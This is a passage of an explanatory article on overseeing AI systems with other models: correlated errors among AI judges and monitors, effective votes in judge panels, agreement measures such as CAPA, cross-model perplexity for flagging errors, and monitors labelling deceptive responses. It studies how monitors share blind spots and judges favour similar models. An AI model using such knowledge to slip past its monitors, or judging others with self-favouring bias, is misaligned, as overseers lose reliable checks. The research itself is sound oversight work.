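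Finally, two systems can read the question differently. One claim was that researchers estimate the average person ingests about 5 grams of plastic a week, roughly the weight of a credit card. Gemini with search answered "Misleading" and Sonar Pro "Mostly True". A commenter pointed out that some researchers did publish that estimate, so the claim is true if it is about what they estimated, even if the estimate was badly wrong. In August, answers to the claim "Slavery is illegal in every country in the world" ranged from "False" to "True". The answer could depend on whether "illegal" means that no law permits slavery or that the law makes it a crime.

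Models also disagree when the text they are given contains all the evidence. Yang and Wang had eight models judge whether Russian television reports attributed economic news to Russian officials. Two of them, Gemma-3-27B and gpt-oss-120B, gave different answers on half of the reports. The choice of model reversed the conclusion of the original study, which had found that state television credits officials with good news more than it blames them for bad. Since the models already have the whole text, resolving the disagreement requires a definition of "attributed" rather than more evidence.

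### Do more capable models become more alike?

If training on enough data led every model to the same picture of the world, disagreements caused by different training should shrink as models improve. Researchers at MIT proposed a version of this idea in 2024, called the Platonic representation hypothesis. A representation is the list of numbers into which a model converts an input such as a sentence or a photo. The hypothesis is that models' representations become more similar as the models become more capable, even if one model learned from text and another from images, because both kinds of data reflect the same world. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026) notes that the hypothesis raised hopes that advanced systems would become easier to compare, combine or align.

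The numbers in one model's list don't correspond to those in another's, so researchers compare relations between inputs instead. They give both models the same *n* items, for example a set of photos to one and the matching captions to the other. A global measure, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), records how similar each model makes every item to every other, and then scores how well the two patterns match. A local measure, mutual nearest neighbours, considers only the *k* items closest to each item:

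mKNN = (1/*n*) Σ |N_A(*i*) ∩ N_B(*i*)| / *k*

N_A(*i*) and N_B(*i*) are the sets of items closest to item *i* in models A and B. If the models share six of the ten nearest neighbours of a typical item, the score is 0.6.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that these scores can rise with model size even when the models share nothing. One reason is width, the length *d* of the list of numbers that represents each item. For two unrelated sets of random numbers covering *n* items, CKA is roughly *d*/(*n* + *d*), or about 0.5 when *n* equals *d*. The local measure's chance score with *k* neighbours is only *k*/(*n* − 1), or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 items, and it doesn't grow with width. The other reason is depth. Each layer of a model produces its own representation, and researchers usually report the best match between any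 layer of one model and any layer of the other. Two models with 40 layers each offer 1,600 pairs, so the best score will be high partly by chance.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the items so that photos no longer go with their own captions, recompute the score many times, including the search for the best pair of layers, and find the threshold τ that shuffled data exceed only about 5% of the time. For a score *s* whose maximum is 1, the corrected score is

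*s*_cal = max((*s* − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

This has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but uses a high chance score instead of the average one. With a threshold of 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models, using 1,024 matched images and texts. Before the correction, CKA rose steadily with the capability of the language model, with a correlation of 0.86. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and they found no systematic increase with size. The correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. As language models became more capable, they agreed more with vision models on which items are close to each other, but not on how close they are or on the overall arrangement. The pattern was the same for video models. Gröger and colleagues call this narrower claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis and describe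 it as a refinement of the Platonic one. They found little evidence for global convergence, which doesn't prove that there is none. The language models they used, from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, are several generations older than those in the fact-checking studies.

Later work disputes how much can be concluded even from the shared neighbourhoods. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that the Platonic claim is about a very strong form of similarity, while neighbour overlap is one of the weaker forms. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measured alignment may partly reflect spurious correlations rather than a shared reality.

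Even the strong form wouldn't guarantee the same answers. Neighbourhoods largely capture what an input is about, so a model may well place "all tests passed" close to "one test failed". Two models could share those neighbours and still disagree about which sentence is true. They could also turn the same representation into different answers. For example, if both treat a claim as 85% likely, a model that answers "True" to anything above 50% will call it "True", while one that reserves "True" for claims above 95% may call it "Mostly True".

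Gemini 3 Pro is a more direct example. The same trained model gave different labels on a quarter of the claims with search than without it. Systems with very different representations can also agree, as when a pocket calculator and a language model both answer that 7 × 8 is 56.

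## When models agree, are they right?

If two monitors each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of questions. Both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%, so an overseer who accepts the answers they agree on will be right 81/82 = 98.8% of the time.

Now suppose the monitors tend to fail on the same questions. Let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the monitors are always wrong together. If both have accuracy *p*, the correlation adds ρ*p*(1 − *p*) to the share of questions they both get right and to the share they both get wrong. With *p* = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5, each share rises by 4.5 percentage points.

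| Error correlation ρ | Both right | Both wrong | They agree | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 1% | 82% | 98.8% |
| 0.5 | 85.5% | 5.5% | 91% | 94.0% |
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 100% | 90% |

Models agree more often than they used to, but their agreement is now weaker evidence that they are right. The odds that one monitor's answer is right are 9 to 1. If a second monitor agrees, the odds rise to 81 to 1 when the two monitors' errors are independent, but only to about 15.5 to 1 when their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

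The overseer can't work out ρ from the agreement rate. Two independent monitors that are each 95.3% accurate would also agree on 91% of questions, and they would be right on 99.8% of those. To tell the two pairs apart, the overseer needs questions with known answers.

### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used published answers from two leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the rate was 42%, but chance was only 13% because most questions had ten options.

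Models from the same company matched on their errors more often, by 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face data and 2 on HELM. A shared base architecture added 8 points on the Hugging Face data. More accurate models also matched on their errors more often, especially on HELM. In the HELM regression, two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13 points more often than two average models did. On the Hugging Face data, the difference was 5 points.

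Models with different brand names can also behave almost identically. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

Larger groups of models can converge on an error too. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. The share of models choosing the most popular wrong answer ranged from about 23%, the level expected from random guessing, to 100%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because that option was superficially attractive.

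### Measuring shared mistakes with CAPA

Cohen's kappa is a poor measure of this problem, since two accurate models score highly just by finding the same correct answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA. It measures how much more two models agree than independent models with the same accuracies would:

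CAPA = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp)

To compute the observed agreement, *c*_obs, one multiplies the two models' probabilities for each answer option, adds up the products for each question, and averages the sums over all questions. The result is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Two models that split 49–51 and 51–49 therefore count as similar, although their top answers differ.

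The expected agreement is

*c*_exp = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) · average of 1/(*m* − 1)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and *m* is the number of options in a question. The first term covers both being right by chance, and the second covers both choosing the same wrong option.

For the monitors with ρ = 0.5, *c*_exp is 0.82 and CAPA is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. On yes-or-no questions with equally accurate parties, CAPA equals the error correlation. Unlike kappa, it is 0 for two 90% accurate parties with independent errors, whatever the mix of true and false claims.

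Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether AI judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models to questions from MMLU-Pro, without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models resemble accurate judges and deserve higher marks. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, but it remained statistically significant for every judge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

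Kim and colleagues explain that a judge without the correct answer compares the model's answer with its own, so it accepts mistakes it would have made itself and rejects right answers it would have missed. In their data, judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. A monitor that shares the overseen system's misconceptions would likewise approve that system's errors, and no disagreement would alert the overseer.

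Goel and colleagues also found that models' errors become more alike as the models improve. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. Average CAPA rose with accuracy on both test collections. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

Part of this trend could come from errors in the tests' answer keys. If the key is wrong on a question, good models will agree on the right answer and the test will count it as a shared error. As models improve, such questions make up a growing share of their apparent mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty doesn't explain the trend, but this finding doesn't rule out wrong answer keys.

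### How many votes is a panel worth?

If each judge is better than chance and errors are independent, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the panel grows. Correlation limits this. The average of *n* independent error indicators, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/*n*. If every pair has correlation ρ, the variance is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. The panel therefore provides as much information about the average error as this many independent judges:

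*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

If nine judges are worth two independent votes, then 1 + 8ρ = 4.5 and ρ is about 0.44. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because *n*_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is about 2.3 votes here.

Results from real panels of models come close to this example. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The ground truth for each of the 1,000 items was the majority label from 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers, the correlation was 0.44 and the panel was equivalent to 1.99 independent votes.

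The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the sentence pairs, and its best member on 71.8%. Kohli simulated judges that had the same individual error patterns but voted independently, and their majority was right about 94% of the time. All nine real judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. All nine missed 51 items, and on 29 of those they gave the same wrong label.

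Sentence pairs like these can be ambiguous, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings that the crowd didn't share. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, and RewardBench doesn't depend on the crowd's reading of a sentence.

Kohli's judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from a newer version of RewardBench. Each was 91–93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so three judges from three companies provided only as much evidence as 1.41 independent votes. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The newer models were individually more reliable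 than Kohli's judges on sentence pairs, but their agreement added less evidence.

Hossain and colleagues warn that *n*_eff doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, used a model that does connect correlation with accuracy. In it, each question has its own probability *q* that a judge will answer correctly, and *q* varies across questions according to a beta distribution with parameters

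α = *ps* and β = (1 − *p*)*s*, where *s* = 1/ρ − 1

Here *p* is the judges' average accuracy. When ρ is high, most questions have a *q* near 0 or 1, so the judges tend to be right or wrong together. If each judge is 90% accurate and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97.2% of the time with three judges and 99.1% with five. If ρ is 0.5, those figures fall to 91.2% and 91.6% in the model.

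Yang, Hou and Yang tested this on juries made by sampling one model several times. Predictions that assumed independent votes differed from the jury's actual accuracy by a median of 8 to 9 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Predictions from the correlated model differed by a median of less than 1 point and never by more than 2. They estimated ρ from the same juries' votes, so the result shows that correlation accounts for the missing gains, but not that the model can forecast a jury's accuracy on new questions. The correlations were 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. With the smallest Qwen3 model, increasing the jury from one vote to five raised its accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

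### Can a better voting rule help?

A majority vote treats agreement between two near-copies the same as agreement between two unrelated judges. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, instead use a model of how the votes depend on each other. If *y* is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, the probability of a set of votes *J* is proportional to

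exp( Σ *h*_i(*y*)*J*_i + Σ *W*_ik(*y*)*J*_i*J*_k )

The first sum runs over judges and the second over pairs of judges. *J*_i is 1 if judge *i* votes "true" and 0 otherwise, *h*_i is that judge's tendency to vote "true", and *W*_ik measures how strongly judges *i* and *k* tend to vote "true" together. Both *h*_i and *W*_ik can differ between true and false claims.

This can reverse a majority verdict. Suppose the second and third judges usually agree when a claim is false and disagree when it is true. If the first votes "false" and the other two vote "true", the agreement between those two is evidence that the claim is false. If the pattern is strong enough, "false" is the better verdict, even though the majority voted "true".

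Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that adding judges doesn't always fix the problem. In one of their cases, each judge is better than chance, but on true claims the whole panel leans heavily one way, usually towards "true" but sometimes towards "false". If half of all claims are true and the panel leans towards "false" on a fifth of those, a rule that assumes the judges' errors are independent will be wrong on 10% of claims, even with unlimited judges. A rule that accounts for the pattern can get nearly all claims right, because votes on false claims are never as lopsided.

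In tests with six AI judges, the method learned the pattern from their votes without being given the correct answers. Compared with a simple majority vote, it raised accuracy from 80% to 90% on whether a passage was relevant to a question, from 69% to 79% on toxic comments and from 60% to 68% on summaries. In a later test with ten judges, Balasubramanian and colleagues reported gains of 7 to 10 percentage points over weighted majority voting.

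Kohli had less success with other voting rules. The stable ones closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting, even when a rule could use correct answers to weight the judges. But those rules ignored the dependence between judges. A rule that used correlations closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on another dataset. The two studies are therefore compatible, but modelling dependence may not help on every dataset. Balasubramanian and colleagues' accuracy tables compare voting rules only with each other, so they don't show whether a panel beats its best judge. In Kohli's study, the best single judge beat the panel on three of four datasets.

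The study of Colombian law shows a similar problem. A majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, yet at least one model was right on 98.4%. The last figure is inflated because, with 15 models, at least one will sometimes pick the right option by luck. Even so, an overseer who could tell which model was right would do far better than one who followed the majority.

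### When consistency does indicate correctness

An overseer with only one monitor can ask it the same question many times. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course collected from three GPT-4.1 models. Each run produced 50 answers per question. Ding measured consistency as the share of answers that matched the most common one, then checked whether that answer was correct.

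Consistency always correlated positively with correctness, but only weakly, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was higher on AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, than on the four-option GPQA questions. One likely reason is that wrong answers rarely match by chance when there are 999 possible wrong answers. This is another reason for an overseer to ask how many tests failed, although a shared misconception can still produce the same wrong number.

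Consistency was least informative for the model that repeated its answers most. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of its GPQA results, and the answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini, when prompted to reason step by step, reached that level in 59% of results and was wrong in 28% of them. These models are old, so their error rates may not apply to current ones. But if a model is consistent on nearly every question, its consistency can't separate right answers from wrong ones. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites earlier work in which error detectors that relied on consistency did worse than chance on errors that a model kept repeating.

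Some consistency did not depend on the content of the answers. When Ding changed the order of the options on 48 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer on only 35% of them. An overseer can run this test without knowing the correct answers.

Checking answers with a second company's model didn't reliably expose the repeated errors. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both failed 14 of the questions Ding compared, and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. Given the wrong answers each model tended to favour, they would match by coincidence only 38% of the time. GPT-4.1 and the more capable Claude Opus 4.7 chose the same wrong option on 6 of the 12 questions they both failed, which is too few to rule out coincidence.

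Consistency was more useful for deciding how much computing to use. In a simulation, Ding stopped collecting answers once there was a consensus. This took 60% fewer answers on average and left the error rate of the majority answer unchanged. The rule avoids sampling that wouldn't change the majority answer, including when that answer is consistently wrong.

### What makes errors less alike?

Many simple ways to vary a panel make little difference. When Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels and added randomness to the answers, the nine judges stayed at 2.15 to 2.17 effective votes. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the figure to 1.94, although in Ding's study it made a single model more accurate. Hossain and colleagues trained a second copy of one judge from a different random starting point, which added only 0.11 votes.

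Using one model per company would remove little of the correlation. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families. The three most similar pairs all came from different families, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the panel was worth 1.93 votes, fewer than the full panel, because the best judges failed on the same hard items.

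Other results on families are mixed. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were more alike within families on one dataset and less alike on another. In the later test by Balasubramanian and colleagues, dependence was generally stronger within families, but on summaries, two DeepSeek models were slightly less dependent on each other than the average cross-family pair. Avoiding models from the same family is sensible, but it removes only a small part of the problem. Models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text, and they face the same plausible wrong answers. No study here separates these causes.

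Mixing strong and weak models lowers correlation much more. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.07 between frontier models and small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Their second dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, contains pairs of answers that differ in safety.

| Panel | Judges | ρ on RewardBench | Effective votes on RewardBench | Majority accuracy on RewardBench | Majority accuracy on PKU-SafeRLHF |
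|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% | 67.3% |
| Five small open-weight models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| All eleven | 11 | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

The mixed panel had the highest number of effective votes on both datasets, but its majority was the most accurate only on PKU-SafeRLHF. On RewardBench, the small models were wrong about a third of the time and the frontier models about a tenth, so the small models' errors hurt the majority's accuracy more than their independence helped it. A weak judge helps a panel most when it is nearly as accurate as the strong judges.

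People are another source of different errors. Kohli estimates that ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. The comparison favours people somewhat, because the same crowd defined the correct answers.

The overseer can also give a judge a reference answer, so that it doesn't have to rely on its own knowledge. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* reports that, across 1,200 answers to business and finance questions, judges without a reference answer agreed with experts mainly on questions the judges could have answered themselves. A reference answer helps only if it doesn't come from the models under review. For a coding task, test results can serve as the reference. They can also be wrong, for example because of a faulty machine, but that kind of error has little to do with what language models misread.

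An independent check can help a lot even if it is no more accurate than the models. When the two 90% accurate monitors with ρ = 0.5 agree, they are right 94.0% of the time. If a third monitor of the same kind also agrees, this rises to 95.5% in the beta model that Yang, Hou and Yang used. If a 90% accurate check with independent errors agrees instead of the third monitor, the figure rises from 94.0% to 99.3%.

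The overseer has to measure error correlation on cases with known answers to know which of these situations it is in. Kohli's estimates of effective votes became stable at about 200 items. Hossain and colleagues used 100 human-labelled examples to choose a voting rule for each of eight collections of factual claims, and the result was a plain majority every time. An overseer can learn little about rare failures from a sample of that size. If two monitors both miss one act of sabotage in a thousand, 200 ordinary cases will probably include no such miss.

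## Does disagreement show a monitor where the error is?

An overseer that receives thousands of answers a day can check only a few against ground truth. It could start with the answers that a second model disagrees with, but this works only if most of those answers are wrong.

### One model's surprise at another's answer

A model's own uncertainty is a poor guide to its mistakes, because it can be low even when the answer is wrong. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) instead measure how unlikely the answer is according to a second model. They call the first model the generator and the second the verifier.

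The generator first writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The verifier then receives the question together with the finished answer. It doesn't write anything. But like any language model, it assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position in a text, so reading the answer once reveals how likely the verifier would have been to write the same tokens. Cross-model perplexity (CMP) combines these probabilities into one score:

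CMP = exp( −(1/*T*) Σ log *p*_v(*y*_t | *x*, *y*_1 … *y*_t−1) )

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the answer, and *p*_v is the probability the verifier assigns to token *y*_t given the question *x* and the earlier tokens. The score is 1 divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities. A high score means that the verifier assigned the answer's tokens low probabilities on average.

In Gorbett and Jana's example, the generator answers "1942" when asked what year the United States entered the Second World War. If the answer is a single token and the verifier gives it a probability of 2%, the score is 1/0.02 = 50. If the probability is 80%, the score is only 1.25. For a two-token answer with probabilities of 50% and 2%, the score is 1/√(0.5 × 0.02) = 10.

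Gorbett and Jana also compute cross-model entropy, which measures the verifier's uncertainty at each position, regardless of which token the generator chose. If the verifier puts nearly all its probability on "1941", its entropy is low and its surprise at "1942" is high.

The experiments used seven open-weight models from five families, with 270 million to 8 billion parameters. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects; TriviaQA, trivia questions asked with and without a passage to consult; and GSM8K, school mathematics problems.

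The results are given as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. On MMLU, cross-model perplexity had a mean AUROC of 0.73 across pairs of models, against 0.59 for the answering model's own entropy, and it was the better signal in 12 of 15 pairs. The difference was largest when Qwen2.5 7B read OLMo-3 7B's answers, with an AUROC of 0.90 for cross-model perplexity and 0.50 for OLMo's own entropy.

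A score with an AUROC of 0.73 is useful for choosing what to check, but it misses many errors. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, and the overseer sets the threshold to flag 10% of the right answers. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, the overseer will check 90 right answers and catch about a third of the wrong ones. With an AUROC of 0.59, the overseer would catch about a sixth for the same number of false alarms.

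Both models make many of the missed errors. For one pair on MMLU, average perplexity was nine times as high when only the generator was wrong as it was in the other cases, while the generator's own entropy hardly changed.

### Reading an answer or working one out

Gorbett and Jana compared their scores with several other ways to find errors. The table shows the mean AUROC for pairs in which the verifier's accuracy was more than 5 percentage points above the generator's.

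| Signal | MMLU | TriviaQA with passage | TriviaQA without passage | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's stated view of whether the answer is correct | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Mismatch with the verifier's own answer | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Variation among ten answers from the generator | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

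Asking the verifier directly whether the answer was correct barely beat guessing, except on GSM8K. The same models' surprise was much more informative than their verdicts. Larger models, which Gorbett and Jana didn't test, may give better verdicts.

Letting the verifier answer the question itself worked at least as well as perplexity everywhere, and far better on mathematics. This is likely because a verifier reading a GSM8K solution sees any faulty steps before the final number, and a number that follows from those steps will have low perplexity. A verifier that works out the problem alone doesn't have those steps to follow. An overseer with enough computation available should therefore have the monitor produce its own answer before it reads the other system's. Gorbett and Jana estimate that this takes up to n times the computation of a single reading, where n is the number of tokens in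 the answer.

Their score also doesn't indicate which step of a solution went wrong, because it averages over all the tokens. In a separate test on GSM8K, they used the score to decide which questions to pass to the stronger model. Scoring only the final answer worked nearly as well as scoring the whole solution (0.665 against 0.682 on their measure of the resulting accuracy gain).

### Does the verifier have to be stronger?

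On MMLU, a larger gap in accuracy between verifier and generator didn't make the signal better. The correlation between the gap and AUROC was 0.12, and some of the best results came from pairs of models of similar size but different families. Gorbett and Jana conclude that for this kind of question, a differently trained peer can be as useful as a stronger model.

On TriviaQA, the correlation was 0.63, and pairs with a large gap averaged an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.59 for pairs with a small gap. If a verifier lacks the relevant piece of trivia, there is little basis for a wrong answer to register as surprising. On GSM8K, there was no significant trend.

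The MMLU result is uncertain because, judging from the published p-values, each correlation rests on only about a dozen pairs. With so few pairs, the true value behind a correlation of 0.12 could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.65, which includes the TriviaQA result. The tests show that diversity can help on multiple-choice questions, but they don't rule out that strength helps too.

More importantly for oversight, the verifier was never less accurate than the generator, whereas overseers often want a cheaper or more trusted model to monitor a more capable one. The closest test to that situation had Qwen2.5 7B check answers on TriviaQA from Mistral 7B, with a gap of one percentage point in accuracy between the two models. The verifier's perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42, meaning it was slightly more often higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Mistral's own entropy had an AUROC of 0.85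 on the same answers.

Suppose a system answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a weaker monitor answers 80% correctly, and their errors are independent. On average, they disagree on 23 of every 100 questions, and the monitor is wrong on 19 of those. An overseer who always sided with the monitor would therefore lower accuracy from 95% to 80%. But an answer the monitor disputes has a 17% chance of being wrong, compared with 5% for answers in general, and the monitor disputes 80% of the system's errors. The weaker monitor can still be useful if the overseer treats its disagreement as a reason to check and is able to check almost a quarter of the answers.

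Perplexity has another weakness that comparing final answers can avoid. It rises when the generator expresses a correct answer in words that the verifier rates as unlikely. Gorbett and Jana note this problem and find cross-model entropy less sensitive to it. The problem matters less for an answer such as "3 tests failed" than for a page of explanation.

### Why disagreement can tell more than agreement

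Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, came across a case of this kind in software work. They built a testbed for comparing models on business tasks, including translating database programs from Oracle to PostgreSQL, another database system. The translating agent checked its own work and marked a program as accepted if it passed every available check.

These checks could miss a great deal because PostgreSQL accepts many functions without confirming that the tables and other functions they mention exist. In a study of 1,448 translation tasks, Grynets and colleagues found that about 78% of the "ok" verdicts proved nothing for this reason. For 216 programs, they ran the originals on a real Oracle database and compared the output. They could show that half of the translations (108) were correct.

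Grynets and colleagues discovered the first silently wrong translation they had accepted by accident, when they tried a second model to save money and it disagreed with the first on one program. They conclude that agreement is weak evidence that an answer is correct, because models share training data and default habits, but that disagreement is strong evidence that something "deserves a look".

One discovery can't establish how often the method works, but a calculation supports the asymmetry between disagreement and agreement. If two models are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, the first model has a 10% chance of being wrong on any given question. When the two disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so that chance rises to 50%. This holds even if the models tend to make the same mistakes, though that tendency makes their agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right.

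The correlation also reduces the share of errors that disagreement reveals. The second model disagrees with 90% of the first model's wrong answers if their errors are independent, but with only 45% if the correlation is 0.5.

Disagreement is weaker evidence of an error when a task has several good answers. Two correct translations of a program can look different, and Grynets and colleagues caution that even a difference in behaviour doesn't prove either model is wrong. Comparing what the two programs print would remove many false alarms but would miss errors that the chosen inputs don't trigger.

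A disagreement can also come from the checking process. During one network outage, the testbed recorded 109 translations as failures when the model had been unreachable. One AI judge gave a different verdict on 16.2% of items when given them again, even with its randomness setting at zero. An overseer can rule out some of these causes with little effort by repeating the check before investigating the answer. Grynets and colleagues similarly look for faults in the test equipment before they blame the model.

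They let AI judges advise on what to examine but never decide whether a translation is correct. Where possible, they decide that by running the program. In one case, a fix to the agent introduced an error into a translation that was still marked as accepted, and only a comparison with Oracle's output exposed the error.

### Labels for what a system did

Many monitors read a log of what an AI system did and judge whether it was deceptive, evasive or harmful, which is a less definite task than checking an answer. Two monitors can agree on every event in the log and still label the behavior differently.

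Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, used GPT-5-Nano, a small OpenAI model, to judge whether other models' responses were deceptive. The monitor saw the question, the model's written reasoning, its final answer and a reference answer. Asad and colleagues compared the monitor's labels with human annotators' labels, leaving out cases that people called unclear.

People agreed with 94% of the monitor's flags for deception (its precision), and the monitor flagged 89% of the responses that people called deceptive (its recall). Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, was 0.92. These figures imply that people called about two thirds of the responses deceptive, and that κ between the monitor and the people was about 0.75.

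The annotators and the monitor were answering slightly different questions. Asad and colleagues told the annotators to call a response deceptive if it would leave the reader with a false impression, and not to infer intent. The monitor's instructions required evidence that the model was misleading someone deliberately. The answers will often match, particularly since three of the study's five sets of instructions to the models called for a falsehood, but they should differ when a model makes an honest error. The high score therefore doesn't establish that the monitor can recognise intent.

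Other AI judges agreed with the monitor less, although they received the same instructions. Asad and colleagues gave three newer models 600 responses, half of which the monitor had flagged. The last column shows how many responses each judge would have flagged, calculated from the published agreement figures.

| Judge | Raw agreement with the monitor | κ with the monitor | Share of responses flagged |
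|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano (the monitor) | – | – | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.7% | 0.63 | about 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 80.2% | 0.60 | about 45% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 69.5% | 0.39 | about 25% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash and the monitor disagreed on 183 responses. Judging by the figures, the monitor alone flagged about 166 of them and Gemini alone about 17. As with Young's two classifiers, such a lopsided split suggests different standards, and Gemini probably required stronger evidence before it labeled a response deceptive. The overseer therefore has to decide how much evidence the label requires instead of rereading the responses.

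Claude Sonnet 5's disagreements with the monitor were more balanced, with about 65 responses flagged only by the monitor and 45 only by Claude. These cases are more worth reading individually, because the two judges flag responses about equally often but disagree about which ones. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna agreed with each other at κ = 0.80, but Asad and colleagues point out that these labels have no ground truth.

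### From what the text contains to what it was for

Agreement also depends on what is being judged. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots follow nine rules meant to prevent unhealthy attachment, such as not claiming to have a human life and not flattering the user. In a first study, their main judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with human annotators at κ = 0.71, close to the 0.76 between two people. A second study measured agreement on each rule separately, with 20 responses per rule. The table shows six of the nine rules. Its last column covers three AI judges, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a much larger set of responses.

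| What the judge has to decide | κ between people | κ between Claude and people | κ between pairs of AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the chatbot claim a body, a home or life experiences? | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.70–0.78 |
| Does it present itself as having emotions? | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.69–0.77 |
| Does it use tactics that prolong the conversation? | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.38–0.66 |
| Does it use speech patterns designed to seem human? | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.24–0.55 |
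| Does it give praise that nobody asked for? | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.68–0.82 |
| Does it go along with wrong or questionable claims? | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.55–0.65 |

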